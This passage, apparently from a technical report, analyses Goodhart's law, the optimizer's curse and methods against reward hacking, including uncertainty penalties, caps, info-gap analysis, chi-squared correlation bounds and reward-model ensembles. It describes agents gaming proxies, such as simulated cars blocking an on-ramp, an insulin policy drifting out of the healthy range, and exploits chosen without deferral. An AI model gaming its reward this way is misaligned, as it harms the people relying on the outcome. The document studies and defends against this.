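Even if the true hypothesis is in the prior, an agent that maximizes the average score across hypotheses may choose an action that is bad under the true one. Demski's first estimate is that the true hypothesis needs a weight above one half to be sure of being taken into account. Suppose every hypothesis rates actions from 0 to 1, and the true hypothesis has weight w. The best action under the true hypothesis has an average score of at least w. An action that is worthless under the true hypothesis but perfect under all the others scores 1 − w, which is more than w whenever w is below one half. If w is above one half, the chosen action must have a true value of at least 2 − 1/w, which is a third of the maximum for w = 0.6 and 89% of it for w = 0.9.

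Demski adds that this worst case is probably too pessimistic. Hypotheses get substantial weight because they fit the same evidence, such as human intuitions and behaviour, so an action that is excellent under most of them is unlikely to be terrible under the rest. But the hypotheses agree mainly about familiar actions. Suppose ten equally weighted hypotheses fit all the measurements in the running example and agree on how often each score occurs. At a score of 6, nine predict a true value of 4.8 and the tenth predicts a loss. If the best ordinary candidate is worth 3.1, the agent still takes the action that scores 6 unless its value under the tenth hypothesis is below about −12.

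In a reply under the post, Armstrong agreed with Demski that realizability is needed, but said that his own research secures it by defining the desired objective as the output of a process that turns observations of people into a value function. The correct answer is then in the hypothesis space by definition, provided the space is large enough. He also argued that designers don't need to foresee every future problem, as long as any problem that arose would count as one under the objective they define.

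The construction guarantees that the agent can represent whatever the process produces, but the designers may have chosen a process whose output isn't what people care about, so the gap between U and V may reappear in the choice of process. Demski's milder answer was that an agent built to cope without realizability would probably be more robust, partly because a large enough hypothesis space may be impractical and partly because people may not have an exact value function to find.

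Armstrong's other reply was that the one-half threshold assumes the true value is roughly linear in resources. If the true value falls steeply when some important ingredient is missing, the agent has a strong reason to keep a little of that ingredient, even when its weight is low.

### A mixture with three hypotheses

A small example can test both positions. An agent has ten hours to improve a piece of software and can divide them between speed, accuracy and privacy. Only one of these matters to the users, and the agent thinks the probability is 40% that it's speed, 35% that it's accuracy and 25% that it's privacy. The agent chooses the split with the highest expected value. Which split that is depends on how value grows with the hours spent on the quality that matters.

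| How value grows with hours | Speed | Accuracy | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 10 hours | 0 | 0 |
| As the square root | 4.6 hours | 3.6 hours | 1.8 hours |
| As the logarithm | 4 hours | 3.5 hours | 2.5 hours |

If value is proportional to hours, the agent does what Demski fears and spends all its hours on speed, so it achieves nothing if privacy is what matters. Yet by its own beliefs the choice is not a mistake, because its expected value is 4.0, compared with 3.3 for an even split. The outcome is a reason to regret the choice only if the probabilities are wrong or value is not proportional to hours.

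Demski makes a related point with an agent that is unsure whether it should produce paperclips or staples. The agent could make an object that serves as both, but if the hybrid is less efficient, the agent may prefer to gamble on one of the two. Likewise, with the software, the agent would choose work that improved all three qualities at once only if that work were more than 40% as effective for each quality as specialized work.

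Armstrong is right if value is logarithmic. The loss then grows without limit as the hours for a quality approach zero, and each quality receives a share of the time equal to its probability. Diminishing returns without that unlimited loss protect an unlikely quality much less. If the probabilities were 50%, 49% and 1%, with privacy at 1%, square-root value would leave privacy about seven seconds of the ten hours, compared with six minutes under logarithmic value.

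Demski mentions an alternative that gives the same protection without assuming anything about the true value. The agent could multiply the hypotheses' ratings, each raised to the power of its weight, instead of adding them. An action rated zero under any hypothesis would then score zero. In the software example, this rule produces the split in the last row even if value is proportional to hours. Demski expects the rule to have its own problems. One is that a single mistaken hypothesis with a tiny weight can reduce an excellent action's score to zero.

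None of these rules allocates time to a quality that every hypothesis omits. If users with poor eyesight can't read the screen but no hypothesis includes accessibility, it gets zero hours in every row. One commenter suggested that the prior doesn't need to contain the true hypothesis, as long as every action that hypothesis would rule out is also ruled out by at least one hypothesis in the prior. This is weaker than realizability, but an agent that averages over the hypotheses can still take an action that only one of them rules out.

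The same commenter expected a good agent to ask its overseer whenever plausible hypotheses disagree sharply. Demski agreed that it would investigate, but only within limits. Eventually the remaining hypotheses may differ only in ways that no evidence it can reasonably gather would settle, and the agent will then optimize whatever mixture of them is left.

### Whether caution belongs in the prior

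Armstrong returned to the dispute in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*. Some designers prefer a cautious rule, such as choosing the action whose worst rating under any hypothesis is highest. Armstrong argues that they must have a reason to expect this rule to work, and that they could use the same reason to improve the Bayesian mixture, which would then let them weigh the danger against other gains.

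He compares the two approaches on a list of variables that might be necessary for anything to have value, such as the existence of conscious minds. Suppose only one variable in a hundred is necessary and the agent can't tell which. Under the mixture, letting one variable go negative lowers the expected value by 1%, so the agent does so only if the gain is large enough. Under the cautious rule, the agent never lets one go negative, however many variables are on the list and however few matter. If one is already negative, the cautious agent will give up almost any amount of ordinary value for a tiny chance of restoring that variable.

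Armstrong also works out which mistakes in a mixture are tolerable. A wrong estimate of how many variables matter only rescales parts of the objective and usually does little harm. Leaving out a variable brings Goodhart's law back in full. So does putting it in the wrong category, because an agent that treats a necessary variable as merely desirable will trade it away. He and Demski largely agree that the designer can be careless about weights but must be careful about what to include.

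A commenter gave an example in which the reason for caution is hard to express as a fixed prior. A driver has to cross a field where an opponent has buried a limited number of landmines along the routes the driver is most likely to take. No single distribution over mine positions is right until the driver has a method for choosing a route, because the positions depend on that method. The driver has to plan against the worst placement, as the cautious rule does, and may do best to choose a route at random. This matters for proxies whenever the people or programs being scored respond to the scoring.

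### Ideal and estimated beliefs

Much of the disagreement arises because people use "the agent's beliefs" to mean two different things. Ideal beliefs use all the information the designer has, weighted correctly and with no limits on computation. Estimated beliefs are what the designer can write down and the program can compute. The theorem that rules out the optimizer's curse applies to an agent that maximizes expected value under ideal beliefs, whereas real agents use estimated beliefs.

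The estimated expected value is then a new proxy with its own error, equal to the corrected score minus the true value. An agent that picks the highest corrected score selects for actions where this error is large. In the running example, the correction only reduces an exploit's error from 106 to 104.8.

Modelling the errors of the error model runs into the same problem if the designer uses the same information. When the designer fits a line that predicts the true values of the measured ordinary actions from their corrected scores, the line has a slope of one and passes through zero, so the second correction leaves every score unchanged, including the 4.8. If a further level of modelling improves the estimate without new data, it uses knowledge that the designer already had and should have put into the first level.

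A second level is worthwhile when it brings in different evidence. Suppose a team built twenty error models for earlier projects and later learned that the actual errors were usually twice as large as predicted. The team can't tell from this record where the next proxy will fail, but it has good reason to distrust its next set of error estimates. Knowledge of where a proxy could break, such as the highest wind speed a gauge was built for, also belongs in the prior. It is easy to leave out because it is not in the dataset.

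### Christian Smith's critique

People who compare charities had the same dispute. Christian Smith spent about two and a half years as a research analyst at GiveWell, which recommends charities, and for most of that time was the main person responsible for its cost-effectiveness models. In *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), he argues that Bayesian corrections are often unrealistic when people understand the uncertainty poorly. He uses "wrong-way reduction" to mean replacing a messy problem with a tidy formula that creates more difficulties than it resolves. He thinks Bayesian methods suit situations in which people can quantify everything that matters, which they cannot do in many real decisions, though he does not think the methods are wrong in the abstract.

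Smith's example is mass treatment for intestinal worms in places where almost all infections are light and cause few obvious symptoms. The case for high expected benefits there rests on a study from an area with much heavier infections and additional species of worm. Analysts extrapolate from that study through a chain of discounts and assumed probabilities, and Smith doubts that anyone can do this reliably. He expects that someone who distrusted such models and surveyed experts instead would fund a different health programme. In this report's terms, light infections are off-distribution, and each discount is part of the prior.

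In the discussion of Smith's post, one commenter pointed out that the correction theorem holds for any prior, so it can't show that a particular prior predicts well. Suppose an agent has 10,000 coins and wants the one that lands heads most often. It knows that one coin lands heads 90% of the time. The others are all fair, but the agent doesn't know this and considers every bias equally likely. It flips each coin ten times. If an unfamiliar coin lands heads all ten times, the agent estimates its chance of heads at 11/12, or about 92%, which is higher than the known coin's 90%. About ten of the fair coins will do this by luck, so the agent picks the 90% coin with a probability of only about 0.006%, which is worse than the 0.01% it would get by choosing at random.

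The agent has applied the Bayesian method correctly, but the coins' biases were not drawn from its prior. A critic of Smith's position replied that the example just gives the reader information the agent lacks, and that an agent with reason to think the coins were fair should have used a different prior. Smith and the critic are both right about the theorem, which turns a good prior into good estimates but does not supply the prior.

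In this case the agent could have discovered its mistake by comparing its prior's predictions with the whole set of results, which is a demanding test. If every bias were equally likely, about one coin in eleven would land heads ten times out of ten, or roughly 900 of the 10,000, but the agent saw about ten. The prior for exploits in the running example is harder to test, because most of the competing priors predict 1,000 measurements without an exploit.

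### What else should guide the choice

Smith's critics also asked what he would put in place of a prior. One said that nobody complaining about bad priors had defined a good one, and that every way of thinking rests on unproven assumptions. Smith suggests favouring options that look good under several models, distrusting those that look good under only one, gathering more information, and preparing society to handle problems that nobody predicted. The critic replied that a Bayesian would do all of this anyway. Counting models doesn't avoid the curse either, because the number of models that favour an option is itself a score, and the option with the highest score was probably lucky in which models people tried.

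Smith pointed to venture capitalists, who make very uncertain investments with a lot of money at stake and rarely do explicit Bayesian calculations. He argued that investors would have adopted such calculations if they worked better. The critic, who had interned at a small venture capital firm, answered that investors do use numerical estimates, and that these are cruder than the ones charity evaluators use. He added that people seldom do explicit Bayesian calculations even in problems that involve no optimization. The example is weak evidence for either side because it mostly shows which methods people find comfortable.

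The critic then compared two groups. One picks the best project, and the other estimates the value of randomly selected projects, so the optimizer's curse does not affect it. The critic asked what advice, apart from the known correction, only the first group should follow. Most of Smith's suggestions would help both groups equally. Another commenter proposed that the more options a group considers, the harder it should look for evidence against each one. The critic accepted this, adding that the estimate should go back up if the group finds none. This advice is specific to optimization because it has the group gather new evidence where errors are most likely after selection, which a better prior can't do.

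### Neth's dilemma

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) argues that these worries reflect a general problem for applying decision theory. A broad utility function covers everything people care about but is too complicated to write down. People can instead use a narrow one, such as income or the number of papers a department publishes. They are then optimizing a proxy, and Neth describes conditions under which this eventually makes things worse.

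The argument uses a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which the state of the world is a list of features. Each feature uses up a limited resource, and the proxy depends on only some of the features. If an omitted feature is above its minimum, the agent can reduce it slightly and use the freed resource to increase a feature in the proxy, which raises the proxy score. So when the proxy score is at its maximum, every omitted feature is at its minimum.

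Neth's example has two features, x and y. The true value is x + y, and a state is feasible if 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. The best feasible state has both features at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. An agent that maximizes x alone ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero, which is a loss from a starting point of 3 each but a small gain from 2 each. To guarantee a loss, Neth adds a condition called Actual Balance, which requires that some omitted feature is currently above its minimum and that every state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. A department that counts publications meets this condition if publishing any number of insignificant papers would leave its research worse off than it is today.

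Accounting for uncertainty does not remove the problem. Neth shows that the results still hold if each feature in the model stands for an expected value. An agent can have accurate probabilities for everything in its proxy and still drive the features the proxy omits to their minimum.

This bears directly on the argument that one should maximize expected value under one's own beliefs. Decision theorists have proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. Some people conclude that an agent only has to obey the axioms and never needs to construct a proxy. Neth replies that this gives very little guidance, because the theorems don't restrict which utility function it is, so an AI system could satisfy every axiom and still kill everyone. Similarly, an agent can update its beliefs with perfect consistency from a prior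 that is badly wrong about the actions it will choose.

Neth acknowledges that the model has limits. Its results describe where optimization ends up but not how fast it gets there, so a proxy may do a lot of good before it fails. In the model, the agent can also trade any feature against any other in arbitrarily small steps. An agent that picks the best of 100 ready-made candidates has much less freedom and may never come near the extreme states that the theorem describes.

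### What "unavailable" can mean

The designer can always write down some prior, even where the data run out. In the running example, a very rough one is enough to prevent the disaster, provided it includes exploits of the right kind.

But suppose the designer also considers windfalls, rare actions that score 6 and are worth +100, and assumes they would be as common as exploits if they existed. An action that scores 6 is now almost certainly one or the other, and its expected value depends on how likely the designer thought each was beforehand. With the best ordinary candidate at 3.1, the agent should take the action that scores 6 if the designer thought windfalls were more than about 6% likelier than exploits, and avoid it otherwise. The 1,000 measurements contain neither, so they can't show which is likelier.

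Someone might argue that exploits must be far more likely than windfalls because there are many more ways to fool a scorer than to be extraordinarily good. Other people can test that reason by looking for counterexamples. If it holds up, the designer doesn't need a precise ratio, because every ratio anyone would defend leads to the same choice. For the purpose of making a decision, an error model is unavailable when priors that fit the evidence equally well lead to different actions and nobody can give a reason to prefer one. A designer can check for this by recomputing the choice under each prior that an informed critic would defend.

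## Inflating the uncertainty outside the data

A designer who cannot choose between priors can be pessimistic instead. When an action scoring 6 might be an exploit or a windfall, a cautious agent declines it. The agent loses the windfalls, but the designer does not have to estimate how likely they are. On this view, the designer only has to assume that the error is large outside the data.

There is a short proof in favour of this approach. Let m be an action's corrected score, and let w be a width such that the action's true value lies within w of m. The agent picks the action with the highest m − w. Call this action a, and let b be any other action it could have taken. The true value of a is at least m − w for a, which is at least m − w for b. The true value of b is at most m + w for b. Therefore

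V(a) ≥ V(b) − 2w(b).

Only the width for b appears in the result. If the designer knows the value of one familiar action to within 0.1, the agent does at most 0.2 worse than that action, even if the widths for the other actions are ten times too large or infinite. This guarantee requires the error to be small only for some acceptable action, whereas a timer accurate to a millisecond protects the agent because its error is small for every program.

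However, the assumed width must be at least as large as the real error for every action the optimizer can reach. This requires less than knowing the error, but it is still an assumption about actions that nobody has measured.

### Penalties, worst cases and refusals

The most common procedure subtracts a penalty from the corrected score:

penalized score = m − λs,

where s is the estimated standard deviation of the error and λ sets the degree of caution. The estimate s often comes from the disagreement between several models. The proof applies if λs is at least as large as the real error.

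A designer can also take a set of possible true-value functions and judge each action by its worst case within the set, which is the cautious rule Armstrong examined. If the set allows every true value to lie anywhere within λs of its estimate, this rule is the same as the penalty. Other sets link the actions' true values so that they cannot all be terrible at once. In either case, the guarantee holds only if the set contains the real true-value function.

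The simplest procedure is to refuse any action outside the range the designer has audited, which amounts to treating the uncertainty about those actions as infinite. This requires some observable feature that separates the dangerous actions from the audited ones.

In the running example, a penalty based on the fitted standard deviation of 0.6 subtracts the same amount from every action, so the exploit still ranks first. The estimated uncertainty therefore has to increase outside the data.

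Suppose the designer keeps s at 0.6 up to a score of 3.2, about the highest among 1,000 audits, and raises s by g for each further point. Above 3.2, the penalized score changes by 0.8 − λg per point. The agent still takes the highest-scoring action, the exploit, if λg is below 0.8, and prefers actions near the edge of the data if λg is above 0.8.

With λ = 2 and g = 0.5, the exploit's penalized score is 0.8, compared with 1.36 for an ordinary action scoring 3.2. The penalty at a score of 6 is only 4.0, while the real error of the corrected score is 104.8, so a penalty can be far too small and still change the choice. But this works only if an ordinary action scores above 2.5, and when one of 100 candidates is an exploit, there is a 54% chance that none of the others does. A penalty as large as the real error would protect the agent even then, if the agent could also decline to act.

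### A cap on the score

A cap at 3.2 excludes every exploit that scores 6, and the agent loses little true value. With 10,000 candidates, the cap also excludes about seven ordinary actions. The average true value of the agent's choice is then 2.5, compared with 3.1 if there were no exploits and no cap.

The result changes if the exploits score exactly 3.2 and everything else stays the same. No ordinary action that the cap permits can outscore them, so the agent takes an exploit whenever one is among the candidates.

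| Exploits score | Rule | Average true value, best of 100 | Average true value, best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | No cap | 1.0 | −62 |
| 6 | Cap at 3.2 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 3.2 | No cap | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| 3.2 | Cap at 3.2 | 0.9 | −62 |

With 10,000 candidates and exploits that score 3.2, the cap causes the disaster. An uncapped agent nearly always finds an ordinary action that scores higher, so it takes an exploit in only 0.07% of choices, compared with 63% for the capped agent. A cap makes the agent choose from just below the limit, so exploits there do the most harm.

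Other features may still identify an exploit with a familiar score. If the action is a computer program, for example, the designer could refuse any program that writes to files the audited programs never touched. Checking more features catches more exploits but also excludes more ordinary actions. On a given feature, a new ordinary action has about a 0.2% chance of falling outside the range seen in 1,000 audits. If the designer checks 1,000 independent features, about 86% of ordinary actions fall outside the range on at least one.

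### Info-gap analysis

Ben-Haim, who asked where a Bayesian gets the probability densities, offers an alternative that does not use them. Info-gap analysis assumes that each true value lies within hs of its estimate, where s is a weight for how uncertain that option is and h is unknown. The designer doesn't choose h. Instead, the designer states the lowest acceptable outcome and picks the option that would remain acceptable for the largest h. This largest h is the option's robustness:

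robustness = (estimate − requirement) / s.

An option whose estimate only just meets the requirement has zero robustness. This responds to the optimizer's curse, since a designer who counts on the full estimate has no margin if the result falls short.

The preferred option can change with the requirement. In the running example, suppose an ordinary action scores 3.2 (estimate 2.56, s = 0.6) and an exploit scores 6 (estimate 4.8, s = 2.0, as above). If the requirement is zero, robustness is 4.3 for the ordinary action and 2.4 for the exploit, so the designer picks the ordinary action. If the requirement is 2, robustness is 0.9 for the ordinary action and 1.4 for the exploit, so the designer picks the exploit. The order reverses at a requirement of 1.6. An ambitious target therefore leads the designer to prefer uncertain options, because the familiar ones can barely meet it.

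Info-gap analysis needs less than a full prior, but it still needs the weights. If s were 0.6 for the exploit as well, the exploit would look more robust at every requirement.

### Uncertainty as a stand-in for error

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) states the necessary assumption explicitly. The method measures how much several value estimates disagree and how much human annotators disagree about an action's reward. Singha assumes that the expected size of the proxy's error is at most some increasing function of these two quantities. Under this assumption, the proxy's expected error must be small for any action on which the value estimates all agree and the annotators all agree.

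Instead of subtracting a penalty, the method divides:

discounted score = μ / (1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h)),

where μ is the average value estimate, σ_m is the disagreement between models and σ_h is the disagreement between annotators. The weights α and β are both 0.5 in the experiments, and λ is 2. Singha prefers division because subtraction can turn a positive score negative and make learning unstable.

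But sometimes a score should turn negative. If the agent can choose to do nothing, and doing nothing has a value of zero, division never makes it decline an action with a positive estimate, however uncertain the estimate is. When estimates are negative, division also raises the scores of uncertain actions. A certain loss of 2 keeps its score of −2, while an uncertain loss of 4, divided by 5, scores −0.8 and ranks higher. Singha's proofs that the score behaves sensibly cover only positive estimates.

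The main tests use small grids in which an agent should reach a goal worth 10 but can collect a misleading reward of 4 at trap squares. On the largest grid, a standard learning agent visited traps about 4,290 times in the last 100 episodes, and the discounting agent visited them 274 times, 93.6% fewer. Three established methods that constrain the policy or lower its value estimates did no better than the standard agent.

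This result is less informative than it looks because the annotators are simulated. One of the three gives ratings with a standard deviation of 1.0 at traps and 0.2 everywhere else, so the annotators disagree most where the proxy is wrong, as the method assumes. The tests show that discounting works when this assumption holds, but they do not test whether real annotators disagree about real exploits, and a persuasive false answer could deceive all of them.

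A comparison on the smallest grid is more useful. Using both signals reduced trap visits from about 16 to nearly zero. Using only model disagreement, which does not depend on the simulated annotators, reduced them to 4. Estimating both kinds of uncertainty without using them to discount the reward only reduced them to 13.5.

It is less clear how well the agent did its actual task. Singha reports an average observed return of 9.1 and an average true return of −4.0 on the smallest grid, but gives the gap between them as 3.2 when it should be 13.1. An agent that never reached the goal and lost 0.1 on each of the 40 steps would also have a true return of −4.0.

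Singha also proposes that the agent defer to a human when its uncertainty is too high, perhaps judged by the ratio of the uncertainty to the size of the value estimate. This ratio can be lower for exploits than for ordinary actions. If the estimated uncertainty is 0.6 everywhere, as in the fitted model of the running example, the ratio is 1.5 for an ordinary action scoring 0.5 and 0.125 for an exploit scoring 6, so the agent would ask for help with the ordinary action and take the exploit without asking.

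### A worst case based on correlation

The methods so far need an uncertainty estimate for each action. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) requires only one number about the proxy, its correlation r with the true value under the base policy, which is the policy that produces the base distribution. The proxy can be wrong by any amount about an action, as long as the base policy takes that action so rarely that the correlation is still r.

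The guarantee depends on how far a new policy moves from the base, as measured by the chi-squared divergence, D. D is one less than the average, across the new policy's choices, of the probability ratios used in reweighting (new policy over base policy). If the base policy takes an exploit once in 10,000 choices and the new policy always takes it, D is 9,999.

Let P be the rise in the average proxy score over the base policy, in standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the rise in average true value, also in standard deviations, is at least

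(P − √((1 − r²)D)) / r.

The agent therefore maximizes its average proxy score minus a penalty of σ√(1 − r²) × √D, where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy score under the base policy. A better proxy has a higher r, so it needs a smaller penalty. The new policy is not allowed to do anything that the base policy never does, because the correlation gives no information about such actions.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the set of all true-value functions that have correlation r with the proxy under the base policy, with a fixed mean and standard deviation. They compute the worst one for each policy and choose the policy whose worst case is best. The worst-case rise in true value is

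rP − √(1 − r²) × √(D − P²).

To see why, measure the proxy and the true value in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy. Any true value in the set then equals r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that, under the base policy, averages zero and is uncorrelated with the proxy. In the worst case, the remainder is lowest exactly where the new policy shifts probability, and its average can fall by at most √(D − P²).

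Both bounds are zero when P = √((1 − r²)D), so they certify the same policies as at least as good as the base. When both are positive, the second gives a stronger guarantee.

In the running example, this approach can protect the agent from an exploit the designer never imagined. Audits of ordinary actions give a correlation of 0.8 between the proxy and the true value, each with a standard deviation of 1. For a policy that always takes the exploit, P is 6 and D is 9,999, so the worst-case rise is 0.8 × 6 − 0.6 × √9,963, or about −55. The agent only has to recognize that the base policy rarely takes the exploit. It can learn this from actions whose true value nobody has measured, and these are usually easy to collect.

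The same formulas apply to best of n. The weights in the discussion of reweighting give D = (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). With r = 0.8, both lower bounds are highest at n = 5, where they guarantee improvements of 0.45 and 0.54. The actual improvement there is about 0.89. Above n = 21, neither bound guarantees any improvement, although best of n stays above the base average until n is around 220.

### What the experiments found

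Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in five simulated settings. In one, a few self-driving cars influence the flow of traffic. The proxy includes average speed, and the true reward depends on commute times. Without a penalty, the cars learned to block a motorway on-ramp. Traffic on the motorway sped up while the cars behind them on the ramp waited indefinitely.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared their penalty with the one developers commonly use when training language models, which is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the probability ratio. For a policy that always takes a one-in-10,000 action, it is 9.2, while the square root of D is 100. The common penalty also compares only the probabilities of actions in each situation, whereas theirs compares how often the two policies reach each situation and take a given action there.

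This matters when small changes accumulate. In a simulation of insulin treatment where the proxy rewards saving money, a policy can give slightly less insulin at each step. Each decision looks normal, but together they can drive the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a broad class of penalties on action probabilities cannot guarantee an improvement in true reward.

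The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better.

| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | Common KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
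| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The penalty prevented the collapse in every setting and improved on the base policy. But for each type of penalty, the researchers tried several strengths and reported the one with the highest true reward. The results show that a good strength exists, but a designer would still have to find it, and one who could measure the true reward that well would have little need for a proxy. The strengths they tried went down to 0.01σ or lower, and the theorem gives 0.01σ for a correlation of 0.99995.

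Liu and colleagues used the same five settings and judged policies by their worst case over the set, on a scale where the base policy scores zero. In traffic, the worst case improved from about −19,600 with the earlier method to −268 with theirs, and in the pandemic setting from about −5.3 million to −63. The true reward with their method was higher than the base policy's in all five settings, but lower than with the earlier method in three.

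These worst cases are still negative. The base policy's worst case is exactly zero, so an agent that fully maximized the objective could not have a negative one. Either the training must have missed the maximum or the estimate of D must have been wrong. Liu and colleagues found evidence of a wrong estimate in the earlier method. That method estimates the probability ratios with a classifier trained to tell the two policies apart, and the classifier had too little training to recognize some unfamiliar situations. Training it longer roughly halved the time the traffic policy spent in situations the base policy never reached. In the pandemic and insulin settings, the classifier found no such situations for any policy, but Liu and colleagues suspect this may be a failure of the classifier.

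A narrower set of possible true rewards can turn a negative guarantee into a positive one, but that guarantee can fail if the assumption behind the set is wrong. In a second version, Liu and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration, with no negative weights. The worst case within this smaller set was 0.20 for traffic and 0.65 for the pandemic. When they evaluated the same policies on features that the true reward uses but the proxy omits, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

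### Choosing the correlation

Both methods depend on r, and neither paper has a principled way to set it when the true reward is unknown. Liu and colleagues trained a policy for each of several values of r and kept the one with the best worst case, which led to values from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. Avoiding the true reward is an improvement, but they computed each policy's worst case with the same r they used to train it. A higher r usually makes the worst case milder for the same policy, so the comparison can favour trusting the proxy more.

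The choice of r matters a lot. Liu and colleagues report results for nine values of r in each of four settings. In 23 of the 36 cases, the trained policy had a lower true reward than the base policy. In the traffic setting, only r values of 0.3 and 0.4 gave an improvement. Some of the worst results came from the lowest values of r, which should have been the most cautious. In theory, an r that is too low should keep the agent at the base policy, so these failures probably come from the training, not the bound.

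The earlier method had similar trouble. Liu and colleagues ran it in the tomato-watering grid with the penalty strengths that the theorem prescribes for the same nine correlations, and the true reward was between 0.11 and 0.84 each time. The base policy's true reward was 5.96, and the method reached 9.10 with a tuned penalty.

Liu and colleagues suggest estimating r from a sample of actions with measured true values and using the lower end of a confidence interval. This is sensible if the sample represents the errors well. In the running example, 1,000 audits that find no exploit give an estimate of about 0.80, with a 95% interval from 0.78 to 0.82. The real correlation is 0.52, because exploits worth −100 add a lot of variance even at a rate of one in 10,000. The usual formula for the interval assumes roughly normal data, and the exploits violate that assumption without appearing in the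 sample.

The mistake is harmless here because best of 5 is still an improvement. If the exploits were worth −10,000 instead, the audits would look the same and the designer would again choose best of 5, which would lower the average true value from −1.0 under the base distribution to −4.1. The theorem doesn't apply in this case because the real correlation is slightly negative. A worst-case set can cover exploits nobody has imagined, but its size depends on a correlation and a standard deviation that unseen exploits can change.

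### When caution leaves nothing to choose

Inflating the uncertainty everywhere can make the agent too cautious. In the running example, suppose the agent has the option of doing nothing, which has a certain value of zero, and the designer subtracts 0.6λ from every corrected score. With λ = 2, the agent acts only on scores above 1.5, so it declines actions with scores between 0 and 1.5 even though they are worth taking on average. With λ above about 4.3, no action inside the audited range beats doing nothing, so an agent with a cap at 3.2 never acts.

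Singha observed a milder form of this in the grid tests. With λ below 2, the agent sometimes returned to the traps, and with λ above 10 it explored less and could fail to reach the goal efficiently.

If the penalty depends on the distance from the base policy, too much caution leads the agent to copy that policy. When r is below about 0.21, a single random draw from the base distribution does better under the correlation bounds than best of n for any n. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that, for any correlation between 0 and 1, there are problems in which some policy improves both the proxy and the true reward but no policy has a positive lower bound. An agent that follows the bound then stays with the base policy and misses the improvement.

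How much improvement this gives up depends on whether good policies lie near the base policy. In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, training with the chi-squared penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the traffic and insulin settings, but 11% in the pandemic setting.

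## Estimating uncertainty from disagreement between models

Designers usually estimate the uncertainty for the penalty by training several reward models, called an ensemble. The models learn from the same data but start from different random values, so they become different functions that fit the data about equally well. Their scores have to be similar where data are plentiful but can differ elsewhere, so the designer uses the spread of the scores as the s in the penalty.

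An ensemble compares only a few functions, all from one training procedure, whereas the measure in *Engression* covers any two functions that agree on the data.

### Combining the scores

There are three common ways to combine the members' scores into one. Suppose five reward models score answer A at 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all score answer B at 2.5.

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3 | 2.5 |
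| Minimum | 2 | 2.5 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 1 | 2.5 |

If the 7 is one model's mistake, the mean still picks A, while the other two rules pick B. The minimum protects the agent as long as at least one model does not overrate the answer, but it can make the agent reject a good answer that only one model underrates.

Reward models trained on comparisons can differ by an arbitrary constant, so their scores need a common scale before they can be compared. Otherwise, a model with a very low constant would always supply the minimum score, and the spread between models would reflect their constants rather than their errors. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) fixes this by adding a small term to the training objective that pulls the two scores in each compared pair toward a sum of zero.

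### Early results in favour

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters as a stand-in for the true value. They used it to label pairs of answers, then trained five much smaller reward models on those labels, varying only the random seed. In a second version, they flipped 25% of the labels to roughly match how often human annotators disagree. They then optimized against the ensemble using both best-of-n sampling, with n up to 12,500, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

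With best-of-n sampling, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over a single reward model, and by up to 75% with the flipped labels. The gold score never began to fall under the minimum rule or the variance penalty, but it did under the mean rule when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the minimum rule and the variance penalty reduced the decline but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large to prevent the decline, and that penalty noticeably lowered its performance.

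Training and running several large models takes a lot of compute. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) put three small scoring layers on one shared network and used the lowest of their scores. This performed as well as an ensemble of three separate models.

Both studies used a larger reward model, the gold model, in place of human judges. An answer that both the gold model and the ensemble overrated would have counted as a success.

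### Twenty-five reward models

Eisenstein and colleagues used human-annotated data to study how much the members of an ensemble differ. Developers usually make a reward model by pretraining a language model on a large body of text and then fine-tuning it on human judgments. The researchers pretrained five models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five differed only in their random seed, which set the starting parameters and the sample of text. The researchers then fine-tuned each model five times for each task, using new seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that stay true to the source.

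On familiar data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two models from different pretraining runs picked different outputs as the best of 16 more than half the time. Reinforcement learning reduced their agreement further. Models that shared a pretraining run agreed more, and they also gave higher scores to each other's top-scoring outputs than models from other runs did.

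Ensembles of five reward models did better when their members came from different pretraining runs. The next table shows how often a larger reward model scored the best of n summaries of Reddit posts above the unoptimized model's summaries.

| Scorer | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
| Ensemble with one pretraining run and five fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Ensemble with five pretraining runs | 90% |

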